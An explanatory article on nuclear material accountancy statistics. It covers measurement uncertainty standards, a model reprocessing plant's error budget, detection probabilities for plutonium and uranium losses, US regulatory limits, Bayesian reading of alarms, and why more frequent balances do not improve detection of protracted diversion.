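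Bottom-up estimates are the only option for a method with too little history. The IAEA publishes these as prospective values, printed in a different colour, until inspectors have collected enough pairs to replace them. For a transportable uranium analyser called COMPUCEA, the experts derived values for solutions by adjusting those for solid samples to allow for the extra dilution and weaker signal. For a newer way of sampling uranium hexafluoride, they proposed a total uncertainty of 0.038% based on 16 pairs of samples, and warned that the figure might change.

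A prospective value may well be too small. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the example of the enrichment meter, a detector that counts the 185.7 keV gamma rays from uranium-235. The count rate is proportional to the enrichment if the item fills the detector's view, the material is uniform and the container wall is like the one used in calibration. Bottom-up calculations for this method gave random errors from under 0.5% to about 1%, but paired data for drums of uranium dioxide gave 2 to 4%.

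The gap is an instance of dark uncertainty, though its likely causes are known in general terms. Inspectors use the detector in a plant where conditions vary, container walls differ in thickness and the drums are less uniform than the calibration standards. The measurement of each drum can therefore have its own bias. This bias looks like random error across a storeroom, but it stays the same each time the drum is measured, so repeated measurements of a single drum would not reveal it.

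A theoretical uncertainty estimate can also be wrong even when it includes every source of error. An operator may calibrate a detector with only three to ten standards. Bonner and colleagues simulated calibrations with five standards and found that the usual approximate formulas predicted both the bias and the overall error poorly. They recommend simulating the whole calibration instead.

An inspector who believed the 0.5% figure would see a difference of 3% as six standard deviations and might accuse an honest operator. The 2022 target for low-enriched uranium oxide measured with a simple low-resolution detector is 3% random and 2% systematic error, so the same difference is unremarkable. This is a good argument for top-down values, but if most plants measure something badly, their poor results become the target. Top-down values also do not show what to improve, whereas a bottom-up budget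 shows which source of uncertainty is largest. The IAEA therefore plans to compare prospective values with later field data, since a large gap between them indicates an incomplete model of the measurement.

### One uncertainty or two

The official handbook for the bottom-up approach is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, first published in the 1990s. It is meant to make results from different laboratories comparable, and most safeguards laboratories had adopted it by 2010. A laboratory that follows it normally reports each result with a single total uncertainty. When experts met to prepare the 2010 ITVs, some of them asked why the tables split every uncertainty into two components, and the IAEA reports a "passionate discussion" of the question.

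The evaluators answered that a total uncertainty alone is not enough, because a balance adds up many results. In the model plant, the 0.28% total for isotope dilution in a hot cell could contribute between 1.6 kg (if all random) and 22 kg (if all systematic) to the standard deviation of a year's input.

The experts compromised by keeping both columns and adding a third for the total. The disagreement over concepts took longer. Martin and Krieger (2014), in *The Analysis of Measurement Errors as Outlined in GUM*, used the example of a straight-line calibration to argue that the IAEA's model already covers calibration, which always produces both systematic and random error. An error in the fitted line affects every later measurement, while the noise in each reading is new. Wuester and Norman (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards and GUM-based Measurement Uncertainty Estimation*, separated the real differences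 from the differences in vocabulary. They did not expect the two approaches to merge, because laboratories have to deliver measurement results, while evaluators have to judge whether a difference in the accounts is significant. Walsh, Burr and Martin, in *Discussion of the IAEA Error Approach to Producing Variance Estimates*, also compared the statistical foundations of the two approaches to try to reconcile them.

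The dispute ended with a joint paper in which evaluators, laboratories and other specialists agreed that the approaches were complementary, showed that they were mathematically equivalent and drew up a common glossary. The equivalence depends on what the laboratory reports. A laboratory that follows the GUM can express a shared error as a covariance between results, which contains the same information as a separate systematic component. If a certificate gives only a total uncertainty, without covariances, the evaluator still has to get the split between random and systematic components from another source.

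### An older standard for the whole balance

Before ITVs, the IAEA used δE, a single figure for the relative uncertainty with which a plant of a given type should be able to close its material balance. It set these values in the 1970s from operating experience. Its glossary gives 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for uranium fuel fabrication, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication, 0.8% for uranium in reprocessing and 1% for plutonium in reprocessing. The values are much larger for separate stores of scrap (4%) and waste (25%).

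The model plant has a throughput of 8,000 kg of plutonium, so a δE of 1% is 80 kg. A reprocessing plant could handle at most 800 kg a year if δE were to stay within one significant quantity. For uranium fabrication, the equivalent limit is 25,000 kg of uranium-235, or 625 tonnes of fuel at 4% enrichment.

The IAEA has never revised these figures and still accepts them as outer limits for a whole balance. An inspector cannot use them to tell whether a plant's scale or its mass spectrometer needs attention. They are also out of date for some plants. The 2022 targets for systematic error are 0.05% for a load cell, 0.05% for uranium content by weighing purified oxide, and 0.1% for the isotope ratio by mass spectrometry. A fabrication plant that met them would have a systematic error of 0.12% in each of its two main flows. If these two errors were independent, they would combine to 0.17%, a little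 over half of δE. Scrap and waste would raise this somewhat.

### The model plant's error budget

ITVs allow a similar calculation for the model plant. The calculation assumes that the plant is new and that all the plutonium leaves as purified nitrate solution in 200 batches, the same number as the input. For both input and output, the operator measures the volume in an accountability tank and analyses a sample by isotope dilution, in a hot cell for the input and a glove box for the output. If each systematic error stays constant all year, its contribution in kilograms is its percentage ITV multiplied by the year's throughput. For a random error, the contribution is that product divided by the square root of 200.

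| Measurement | Random (kg) | Systematic (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Input volume | 0.3 | 8 |
| Input sampling | 1.7 | 16 |
| Input analysis | 1.1 | 16 |
| Output volume | 0.3 | 8 |
| Output sampling | 1.1 | not yet defined |
| Output analysis | 0.8 | 8 |
| Combined | 2.5 | 26.5 |

Together the two columns give a σMUF of 26.6 kg, which is more than three significant quantities and about a third of the 80 kg that δE would allow.

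The budget omits several things, most of which would change it little. Isotope dilution gives plutonium per gram of solution, so the operator also has to measure the density, which raises σMUF to 27.2 kg. If 16 kg of plutonium a year left in highly radioactive liquid waste, with systematic errors of 5% in sampling, 7% in analysis and 1% in volume, the waste would add a negligible 1.4 kg in quadrature. Plutonium in process vessels at inventory time could matter more, depending on how thoroughly the operator cleans them out. The most awkward omission is output sampling, which has no listed value, so the budget has to treat its error as zero. A systematic error of 0.2% there, equal to the one at the input, would raise σMUF to 31 kg.

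Equipment makes a bigger difference. With the targets for older tanks and for diluted samples, σMUF rises to 40 kg, half of the δE figure. Part of the remaining gap is presumably due to waste, hold-up and inventories, which δE covers and this budget does not, so better measurement probably does not explain the whole fall from 80 kg to 27 kg. Replacing isotope dilution at the input with the faster hybrid K-edge method in the new plant would give 45 kg. Improving the output measurements would achieve little, because nearly all the error comes from the input. If the plant shipped pure oxide powder and the operator weighed it to the ITV for an electronic balance and analysed it by the best method in the tables, σMUF would still be about 24 kg.

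Calibration has a larger effect than any of these choices. If all five systematic errors took new, independent values every month, their combined contribution would fall from 26.5 to 7.7 kg, and σMUF would be about 8 kg, or one significant quantity.

Whether a real plant could achieve that depends on what causes each error. The ITVs cannot be used to determine this, because inspections several months apart cannot show how long an error lasted between them. A laboratory can prepare a new calibration for isotope dilution every month. The systematic error in input sampling comes from evaporation as air lifts the solution from the tank to the sampling point, and recalibrating the instruments does not reduce it. If that error stays the same all year while the other four change monthly, σMUF is 17 kg. Calibrating a tank to 0.1% is also slow and requires stable temperatures and a carefully designed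 procedure. If the tank errors also last all year and only the laboratory's errors change monthly, σMUF is 20 kg.

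## What size of loss a single balance can detect

At the 2022 target values, measurement error alone gives the model plant's yearly MUF a standard deviation of about 27 kg, or about 8 kg if all the systematic errors change every month. The IAEA's older standard for a whole balance, δE, allows 80 kg. The size of loss the inspector would notice also depends on the rule for deciding that MUF is too large.

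### The one-sided test

The usual test sets the threshold at k × σMUF. If nothing is missing, MUF has a normal distribution centred on zero, and the false alarm probability is 1 − Φ(k). Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. A k of 1.645 gives a false alarm probability of 5%, 2.33 gives 1%, and 3 gives 0.13%. According to Burr and colleagues, k is between 2 and 3 in practice.

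Now suppose L kg is missing and nobody has altered the records. The measurement errors are as before, but the distribution of MUF is centred on L. The test misses the loss if the error is less than kσ − L, which happens with probability Φ(k − L/σ). The normal curve is symmetrical, so the chance of an alarm is

detection probability = Φ(L/σ − k)

Avenhaus, Gupta and Singh gave this formula in *Safeguards Statements Based on Relevant Components of Material Unaccounted For (MUF)* (1972), a paper for an IAEA working group that met in October 1971.

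If the loss equals the threshold, L/σ equals k and the test detects the loss half the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss must exceed the threshold by 1.645σ. A 5% false alarm rate puts the threshold at 1.645σ, so the loss must be 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ. At the same false alarm rate, a 90% chance of detection requires a loss of 2.93σ.

Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the loss that the test detects with 95% probability by only about a fifth, from 3.29σ to 3.97σ. In an example from Avenhaus and colleagues, σ is 0.6% of the material fed into the plant, so the detectable loss rises from 2% of the feed to 2.4% (they read 2.5% off a chart). Raising the detection probability from 95% to 99% while keeping the false alarm rate at 5% increases the detectable loss by the same amount.

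The test is one-sided, meaning it reacts only to apparent losses. A two-sided test would split the 5% between losses and gains, raising the upper threshold to 1.96σ and the detectable loss to 3.60σ. Avenhaus and colleagues preferred the one-sided version because an inspectorate is looking for missing material and the formula is simpler. An apparent gain of 30 kg still needs an explanation, since it may come from a bookkeeping error that also hides a loss.

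### Eight kilograms of plutonium

To detect the loss of one significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg) with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate, a plant needs a σMUF of no more than 8/3.29 = 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the model plant's yearly throughput. The 2022 target for weighing a single container on an electronic balance is also 0.03%, so the operator would have to close the whole material balance, including dissolved fuel and waste, as accurately as a good laboratory weighs one container.

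The table gives the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg in one balance.

| σMUF | k = 1.645 (5% false alarms) | k = 2.33 (1%) | k = 3 (0.13%) | Loss detected with 95% probability at k = 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 kg | 95% | 84% | 63% | 8 kg |
| 8 kg | 26% | 9% | 2% | 26 kg |
| 27 kg | 9% | 2% | 0.3% | 89 kg |
| 80 kg | 6% | 1% | 0.2% | 263 kg |

With σMUF at 80 kg, the test is close to useless for detecting the loss of a significant quantity. It would catch 6% of such diversions, while raising an alarm at random in one year out of twenty would catch 5%. With σMUF at 27 kg, the test would have a 50% chance of detecting a loss of 44 kg and a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 89 kg, or eleven significant quantities.

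Raising k to 3 reduces false alarms to about one in 740 balances. When σMUF is 2.4 kg, this may justify the lower detection probability, since the test still detects nearly two diversions in three. When σMUF is 8 kg, the same change reduces the detection probability from 26% to 2%.

Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem either. For a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg when σMUF is 27 kg, k would have to be −1.35, which puts the threshold at −36 kg. The inspector would then raise an alarm even when the plant seemed to have gained 30 kg, and would do so in 91% of years with nothing missing.

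### A uranium fuel plant

The same test works much better at a plant that makes low-enriched uranium fuel, because a significant quantity is a larger share of what passes through. Reardon, Mullen and Harms modelled plants of three sizes for the IAEA in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (1981). They assumed 3% enrichment, at which 2,500 kg of uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235. They put σMUF at about 0.3% of throughput, in line with the IAEA's δE for such plants.

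In the 400-tonne plant, σMUF is 1,189 kg, so the threshold for 5% false alarms is 1,956 kg. A loss of 2,500 kg exceeds it by 544 kg, or 0.46σ, and Φ(0.46) is 68%. The results for one balance a year at each size are:

| Uranium throughput | σMUF | Significant quantity as share of throughput | Chance of detecting its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 t | 596 kg | 1.25% | 99% |
| 400 t | 1,189 kg | 0.63% | 68% |
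| 600 t | 1,781 kg | 0.42% | 40% |

In these plants, the detection probability falls as plant size increases, even at the same percentage error, because σMUF grows in proportion to throughput while the significant quantity stays at 2,500 kg. A plant with this percentage error can meet the 95% goal up to a throughput of about 255 tonnes a year. Inventory matters less. When Reardon and colleagues raised it from 34% to 81% of yearly throughput, σMUF rose only from 0.30% to 0.37%.

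These figures assume honest records. Reardon and colleagues also calculated a harder case, in which the state may falsify some entries and inspectors check samples of the fuel pellets. The probability of detection then falls to 90%, 50% and 26% for the three sizes. But the measurement errors they used date from 1981. The 2022 targets suggest that a modern 600-tonne plant could get σMUF down to 0.17% of throughput, before counting scrap and waste. It would then detect the loss of a significant quantity 79% of the time. Inspectors can't expect a similar improvement at the model reprocessing plant, where 8 kg is 0.1% of throughput.

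### Miller's 246 kilograms

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the best-known calculation of this kind in 1990, in a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that campaigned against the civil use of plutonium. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports it. Miller took a plant the size of Rokkasho in Japan, designed for 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, with one physical inventory a year. The calculation used the IAEA's own formula for the smallest loss that accountancy could be expected to detect:

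E = 3.29 × δ × A

Here δ is the relative uncertainty of the balance and A is the throughput between inventories. With δ at 1%, E came to 246 kg, more than thirty significant quantities. These figures imply that Miller assumed a throughput of about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, made a similar calculation in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). It assumed fuel with 0.8% plutonium, which gives a σMUF of 64 kg and a detectable loss of 211 kg. With measurements five times as good, the detectable loss would still be 42 kg, or about five significant quantities.

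The IAEA knew that large plants could not meet the goal of 8 kg. Through the mid-1980s it judged them against a looser standard, the accountancy verification goal, which was 8 kg or 3.3% of yearly plutonium throughput, whichever was larger. The 3.3% comes from the 3.29σ rule with σ at 1% of throughput. For plants handling up to about 30 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the looser goal was still close to 8 kg, and the Tokai plant in Japan was the only fully safeguarded plant above that size. For the model plant, the goal would have been 264 kg. A plant of that size could therefore meet the standard and still lose dozens of weapons' worth of plutonium, probably without anyone noticing.

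The IAEA phased out the standard, and its revised 1991 criteria do not mention it. Lyman notes that some people saw this as a step towards stricter accountancy, but suggests it could equally be a way to conceal "embarrassingly poor capabilities". In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) object that the IAEA had fitted the original standard to what existing measurements could achieve.

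Miller's result depends heavily on the 1% value for δE. The IAEA still listed the same value in 2001, which Lyman calls perhaps the best indication of how little measurement had improved. That is weak evidence, because δE has stayed the same since the 1970s regardless of whether laboratory measurements improved. The designers of Thorp, a large British reprocessing plant, expected a σMUF of 6.7 kg for a yearly balance taken after washing out the process. If they were right, the detectable loss would be 22 kg, less than a tenth of Miller's figure.

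But the designers warned that the plant might not achieve this. IAEA specialists cited by the Office of Technology Assessment had found biases of more than 1% in measurements of plutonium solutions, ten times the target values of the day. The σMUF of 27 kg derived from the 2022 targets lies between the two positions and gives a detectable loss of 89 kg. Miller's number is probably too high for a well-run modern plant, but the conclusion would hold even if σMUF were three or even ten times smaller.

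### Planning guides or performance criteria

Miller thought it reasonable to treat the detection goals as performance criteria, so that a plant where inspectors could not detect the loss of 8 kg would not count as effectively safeguarded. One reason was the credibility of the international system. The other was theft by employees, which the IAEA is not responsible for preventing, but a national accounting system good enough to meet the IAEA's goals would also help an operator notice an insider taking plutonium.

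Lyman agrees and also argues that the goals themselves are too lax. Lyman would have inspectors accept more false alarms in exchange for a better chance of detecting a loss, and points out that the public had learned to put up with false alarms at airports after the attacks of September 2001.

Accepting more false alarms gives a high chance of detection only where σMUF is already small. If σMUF is 2.4 kg, allowing 10% false alarms instead of 5% raises the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg from 95% to 98%. If it is 27 kg, allowing even 20% false alarms raises that chance to only 29%. Kuperman and colleagues, including Lyman, also warn that operators who face frequent false alarms may start to ignore them or switch the detection system off.

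The defence of the IAEA rests on the purpose of the goals, which came from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts set up in 1975. According to Cochran, the group submitted its figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating how safeguards were carried out, expressly not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. His account is more credible because he is a critic of the agency. On this reading, a planner uses 8 kg and 95% to decide how many items to measure and how often to visit, and a plant where accountancy falls short of those figures has not failed any test.

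IAEA experts said that the difficulties of reprocessing plants had never prevented inspectors from attaining their "inspection goals", though they conceded that the technical credibility of safeguards there needed improvement. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that these goals refer to a detailed list of tasks, such as verifying records, counting items and taking measurements. Inspectors can therefore attain their goals at a plant where they have only a 9% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg.

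The defenders are right that nobody promised 95%. But calling a figure a planning guide does not change the detection probability, and a government deciding whether to trust a neighbour's reprocessing plant needs to know it. The more substantial disagreement is over whether other evidence makes up for what a yearly balance cannot show. IAEA officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that more frequent accounting and better statistics made large plants "safeguardable". John Googin of Oak Ridge National Laboratory replied, in effect, that even well-meaning operators of a large plant do not always know where significant amounts of material are.

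### A legal limit on σMUF

US law sets a binding limit on the uncertainty of the balance, though not directly on the detectable loss. *Quality assurance and accounting requirements* (eCFR), section 74.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, covers civilian licensees with the most sensitive materials. They must take a physical inventory at least every six months, keep the standard error of the inventory difference (the American term for σMUF) below 0.1% of "active inventory", and report any higher value. They must also investigate and report any inventory difference that exceeds both three standard errors and 200 g of plutonium.

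Active inventory is larger than throughput. The eCFR defines it as the sum of the opening inventory, the closing inventory, all material received and all material sent out, excluding any value that appears more than once and comes from the same measurement. The model plant takes in 4,000 kg of plutonium and sends out 4,000 kg in six months. If its vessels are nearly empty at each inventory, its active inventory is about 8,000 kg and the limit would be 8 kg.

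For this plant, the American limit on σMUF happens to equal one significant quantity, 8 kg. At the 2022 target values, with no change of calibration, the plant's half-yearly σMUF would be about 13 kg, so it would not comply. If σMUF were exactly at the limit, the operator would have to investigate an inventory difference above 24 kg. A loss of 8 kg would have a 2% chance of triggering an investigation, and the loss detectable with 95% probability would be 37 kg. The American rules are thus stricter than δE about measurement uncertainty but set a high threshold for investigation, and a large plant could comply with both parts and still be unable to detect the loss of one significant quantity reliably.

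For a small plant with an active inventory of 500 kg, the limit requires a standard error below 0.5 kg, and an inventory difference of 1.5 kg leads to an investigation. The rule guarantees a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg for active inventories up to about 1,700 kg. A percentage limit is therefore sufficient for plants of moderate size, but it becomes less protective as a plant grows, like the accountancy verification goal.

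The limits for less sensitive materials are slightly looser. For material of moderate strategic significance, the regulations published on FindLaw limit the standard error to 0.125% of active inventory and keep the trigger at three standard errors. For plants with low-enriched uranium, they require twice the standard error to be below 9 kg of uranium-235 or 0.25% of active inventory, whichever is greater. The plants that Reardon and colleagues modelled would be close to that limit.

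The regulators did set a detection probability for monitoring material inside the process, which licensees with the most sensitive materials have also had to do since a 1987 reform described in the NRC's *Standard Format and Content Acceptance Criteria for the Material Control and Accounting* (1995). For the most attractive material, the eCFR requires a test with a 95% chance of detecting, within three working days, an abrupt loss of five "formula kilograms", equivalent to 2 kg of plutonium.

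### What an alarm says about diversion

The probability that an alarm means someone has taken plutonium depends partly on how likely a diversion was to begin with, so a 5% false alarm probability does not make an alarm 95% certain to be real. In Miller's example, an alarm goes off when MUF exceeds 123 kg, and a true loss of 246 kg would set it off 95% of the time. Lyman comes close to confusing these probabilities when explaining Miller's 246 kg, writing that a diversion would have to exceed that amount before one could conclude "with 95% certainty" that it had occurred.

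Bayes' rule combines the two. Let p be the probability of a diversion before anyone sees the balance, D the detection probability and α the false alarm probability. After an alarm, the probability of diversion is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)α)

Suppose the state took either 8 kg or nothing during the year. The table compares an analyst who gives diversion a 1% chance before the test with one who gives it 10%. Both use a test with a 5% false alarm rate.

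| σMUF | 1% beforehand: after an alarm | 1% beforehand: after no alarm | 10% beforehand: after an alarm | 10% beforehand: after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 kg | 16% | 0.05% | 68% | 0.5% |
| 8 kg | 5% | 0.8% | 37% | 8% |
| 27 kg | 1.8% | 1.0% | 16% | 9.6% |

Even at the plant that meets the detection goal, the first analyst should regard an alarm as probably false. The absence of an alarm there is more informative, because it should lower the analyst's estimate of the probability of diversion about twentyfold. At 27 kg, neither result should change anyone's estimate much.

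The size of MUF carries more information than whether it sets off the alarm. The ratio of its likelihood if L is missing to its likelihood if nothing is missing is exp[L(MUF − L/2)/σ²], which equals 1 when MUF is half of L. When σMUF is 2.4 kg, the alarm threshold is 3.95 kg. A MUF of 4 kg therefore sets off the alarm, but it is equally likely whether 8 kg or nothing is missing, so the first analyst's probability of a loss should stay at 1%. A MUF of 8 kg would raise that probability to 72%.

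These figures assume that measurement error is the only innocent cause of a large MUF, but hold-up, unmeasured waste and clerical mistakes can also cause one. If they set off the alarm in another 10% of years without diversion, the 16% in the table falls to 6%. Kuperman and colleagues point out that inspectors cannot rule out diversion or theft until someone finds the cause, which may require dismantling equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment says that a large MUF would "rarely be definitive" as evidence of diversion, since the material must also have left the plant by some plausible route.

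It is just as easy to read too much into an insignificant MUF. If σMUF is 27 kg and MUF is exactly zero, the first analyst's 1% probability of a loss falls only to 0.96%. A state that had taken 40 kg would escape an alarm more often than not. An inspector could add 1.645σMUF to MUF and report the result as an upper limit on the loss, instead of reporting that MUF was not significant. For a MUF of 5 kg, the limit would be 49 kg, and a government would learn much more from it about what the accounts can exclude.

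Avenhaus and colleagues proposed a second test before treating a significant MUF as suspicious. In an analysis of more than 200 past MUF values, measurement error explained most of the variation, but the average was always slightly positive, which they attributed to unmeasured process losses. If MUF exceeds the first threshold, the inspectorate therefore adds the historical average to the threshold and tests again. It investigates further only if MUF also exceeds the second threshold.

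Suppose a plant with a σMUF of 8 kg has an average process loss of 5 kg a year. A threshold based on measurement error alone would give false alarms in 15% of years, and adding 5 kg to it would bring the rate back to 5%. This correction is safe only if the past losses really were process losses. A state that had taken 5 kg every year since the plant opened would have produced the same average, and the higher threshold would allow it to continue.

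## Why more frequent balances do not reveal a slow loss better

A state that takes 5 kg of plutonium every year relies on each year's loss being too small to notice, and it could use the same method within a year by taking a little every month. Safeguards specialists call a loss abrupt if it happens within one balance period and protracted if it extends over several. The label therefore depends on how often the plant calculates a balance. If a state removes 8 kg steadily from January to June, the loss is abrupt for a plant with yearly balances and protracted for a plant with monthly ones.

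Near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator strikes a balance every few days or weeks without shutting the plant down, was meant to find losses sooner and to make them easier to detect. Less material passes through a plant in a month than in a year, so the measurement error in each balance is smaller. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) discusses both aims and explains why the second fails. If a state spreads its loss in the way that is hardest to detect, the inspector's best test ignores the intermediate inventories.

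### Twelve monthly tests or one yearly test

Suppose all the model plant's systematic errors change every month and the operator leaves almost nothing in the vessels at each inventory. The twelve monthly balances are then independent, and each has a σMUF of 2.33 kg. Their sum, the MUF for the year, has a standard deviation of 2.33 × √12 = 8.07 kg.

An inspector who tests only the yearly sum, with a false alarm probability of 5%, sets the threshold at 13.3 kg. If the inspector instead ran twelve monthly tests at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46%. To keep that chance at 5%, the inspector has to reduce the probability for each test to 0.43%, which puts the monthly threshold at 2.63σ, or 6.1 kg.

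If the state takes 8 kg in a single month, that month's balance contains a loss of 3.4σ and exceeds the threshold 79% of the time. False alarms in other months raise the chance of at least one alarm in the year to 80%. If the state instead takes 0.67 kg every month, the loss in each balance is only 0.29σ. This raises the chance of an alarm in any one month from 0.43% to 0.95%, or 11% over the year. A test on the yearly sum has a 26% chance of detecting the loss in both cases, because the sum depends only on the total amount taken.

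The table adds quarterly tests, also with a false alarm probability of 5% for the whole year. A loss lasting three or six months fills one or two whole quarters.

| How the state takes 8 kg | Twelve monthly tests | Four quarterly tests | One yearly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one month | 80% | 42% | 26% |
| Evenly over three months | 22% | 42% | 26% |
| Evenly over six months | 14% | 22% | 26% |
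| Evenly over twelve months | 11% | 15% | 26% |

A state only has to stretch the removal over three months to make monthly testing less effective than a yearly test. The gap is wider for larger amounts. The yearly test has a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 26.6 kg, but if the state spreads that loss evenly, monthly tests have only a 43% chance.

Testing each month separately is a crude use of the data, because twelve balances that are all slightly too high would not trigger an alarm, even though together they are suspicious. One might hope that a cleverer combination of the monthly figures would do better than their sum.

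### The premises of the theorem

In 1981, Avenhaus and Jaech showed in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* that, under several assumptions, no combination of more frequent balances does better than a single balance over the whole period against a state that chooses its pattern of diversion well.

The inspectorate first fixes a reference period, such as a year, in which the plant closes n balances. The measurement errors are normally distributed, and the inspector knows their covariance matrix V. V has the variance of each balance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of balances elsewhere. The operator's records are honest, so any loss appears in MUF.

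The total loss L is also fixed. The state divides it into nonnegative amounts m₁ to mₙ, one for each period. Without a fixed total, the state could always make detection less likely by taking less.

Because the false alarm probability is fixed for the whole period, a procedure with more tests has to use higher thresholds, as in the monthly example. It therefore cannot gain detection probability just by raising more alarms.

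The analysis assumes that the state knows the test and chooses the pattern of diversion least likely to set it off. The inspector doesn't know the pattern, so he looks for the test whose lowest probability of detection across all patterns is highest. Avenhaus and colleagues call this value the guaranteed probability of detection. The assumption is reasonable for a government, since the methods are public and the operator has the data needed to calculate V. It is less convincing for an employee who steals when an opportunity arises.

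### A sketch of the proof

Imagine first that the inspector knows the pattern m = (m₁, …, mₙ). The inspector then has to decide between two explanations of the balances: either their expected values are all zero, or they are m₁ to mₙ. According to a lemma by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, the most powerful test at a given false alarm probability compares how likely the data are under each explanation. For normal errors, this means adding up the balances with weights V⁻¹m and comparing the result with a threshold. If the balances are independent, the weight of balance i is mᵢ/σᵢ², so the balances that count most are those with a large expected loss and a small error. The detection probability is

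Φ(√(mᵀV⁻¹m) − k)

For a single balance this reduces to the earlier formula, Φ(L/σ − k).

The state wants to make mᵀV⁻¹m as small as possible while the amounts still add up to L. The solution is

m* = L × Ve / (eᵀVe)

where e is a column of n ones. Multiplying V by e adds up each row of the matrix, so the state should take material in proportion to the row sums. The inspector's best weights against this pattern are proportional to V⁻¹Ve, which is e. Every balance gets the same weight, and the best test is the plain sum of all the MUFs.

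When the inspector tests the sum, the detection probability depends only on the total loss, so the state gains nothing by changing its pattern. The lemma shows that no test does better against m*, so no test can guarantee a detection probability higher than Φ(L/σ − k), where σ² = eᵀVe is the variance of the yearly MUF.

The state's pattern works because it looks like measurement error. The row sum for a month is the covariance between that month's balance and the yearly total. If nothing were missing and measurement error alone had produced a yearly MUF of 8 kg, the months would on average contribute to it in the proportions of m*. So once the inspector knows the yearly total, the monthly figures provide no further evidence of a loss.

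The argument fails if a row sum is negative, because the state would then have to put material back during that period. The inspector could then do somewhat better than the plain sum. Row sums cannot be negative when the errors in transfers and inventories are random and independent, because each row sum is then a sum of variances.

### When neighbouring balances share an inventory

In the monthly example all the row sums are equal, so the state's best pattern is an even one. A plant that keeps material in its vessels is different, because neighbouring balances share an inventory error. Burr and Hamada report in *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data* that, for such a plant, Avenhaus and Jaech used standard deviations of 1 unit for the random error in each inventory and 0.5 units for each month's net transfers.

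A monthly balance then has a variance of 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, and neighbouring balances have a covariance of −1. The errors in the eleven intermediate inventories cancel in the yearly sum, leaving a variance of 1 + 1 + 12 × 0.25 = 5. The first and last rows of V each add up to 1.25, and the ten rows between them each add up to 0.25. The loss is therefore hardest to detect if the state takes a quarter of the total in the first month, a quarter in the last and 5% in each of the others. An error in an intermediate inventory affects two balances in opposite directions, which helps the inspector recognize it. The errors in the year's opening and closing inventories each affect only one balance, so a loss is harder to distinguish from them.

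The yearly sum has a 95% chance of detecting a total loss of 7.4 units, however the state spreads it. Separate monthly tests would have less than a 25% chance against the state's best pattern. If the inspector expected an even loss, the Neyman-Pearson weights for the first and last balances would be less than half those for the middle ones. This would raise the detection probability to 98% if the loss was even. But a state that knew the weights could take all 7.4 units in the first and last months, which would lower the probability to 61%.

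The plain sum is also easier to calculate correctly, because it requires only the standard deviation of the yearly MUF. The weights require inverting the covariance matrix, and Burr and Hamada warn that inverting an estimated matrix can magnify the errors in it.

### Systematic errors that last all year

Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors. Burr and Hamada (2013), in *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, included systematic errors when they repeated the comparison between yearly and more frequent tests. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the results confirmed that more frequent balances do not increase the probability of detecting a protracted loss. The proof also suggests this, because it holds for any covariance matrix with non-negative row sums, and a systematic error in the transfers adds the same positive amount to every entry that falls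 within one calibration.

If nobody recalibrates the model plant's instruments during the year, the standard deviation of a monthly balance is still about 2.3 kg, but most of the error is the same every month. The yearly σMUF is therefore back at 26.6 kg, and a test on the yearly sum has only a 9% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg. If the state takes the 8 kg evenly over the year, monthly tests can come very close to that 9% but cannot exceed it.

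Monthly recalibration raises the yearly test's chance of detecting a slow loss from 9% to 26%. This gain comes entirely from the new calibrations, so the inspector gets it without closing any monthly balances.

For an abrupt loss, a constant systematic error makes monthly balances more useful. The error shifts all twelve balances by the same amount, so it cancels when the inspector compares one month with the average of the other eleven. The difference has a standard deviation of about 0.75 kg. A loss of 8 kg in one month is more than ten times as large and would be almost impossible to miss once the other months' figures were in.

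### Dividing the plant into smaller areas

Avenhaus and Jaech's result also applies when an inspectorate divides a plant into n areas and closes a balance for each. V then describes the errors of the areas instead of the months, and the rest of the proof is the same. The areas' MUFs add up to the MUF of the whole plant, and testing that total gives the highest guaranteed probability of detection.

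Each new boundary also requires a new measurement. Suppose the errors in measuring a plant's input, its output, and a transfer between its two areas each have a standard deviation of 2 kg. The balance for the whole plant includes the input and output errors, and the balance for each area includes one of those errors and the transfer error, so all three balances have a σMUF of 2.83 kg. For a loss of 8 kg and a false alarm probability of 5%, the test of the whole plant has an 88% chance of detection. If the state takes 4 kg from each area, separate tests have about a 55% chance. Even if it takes all 8 kg from one area, the separate tests have only about an 82% chance.

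Dividing the plant into two areas can help detect a loss from one of them if transfers between them are measured more accurately. With a transfer error of 0.5 kg, separate tests have a 97% chance of detecting 8 kg taken from one area. If the state takes half from each area, the chance is 75%, which is still lower than with a single test of the whole plant.

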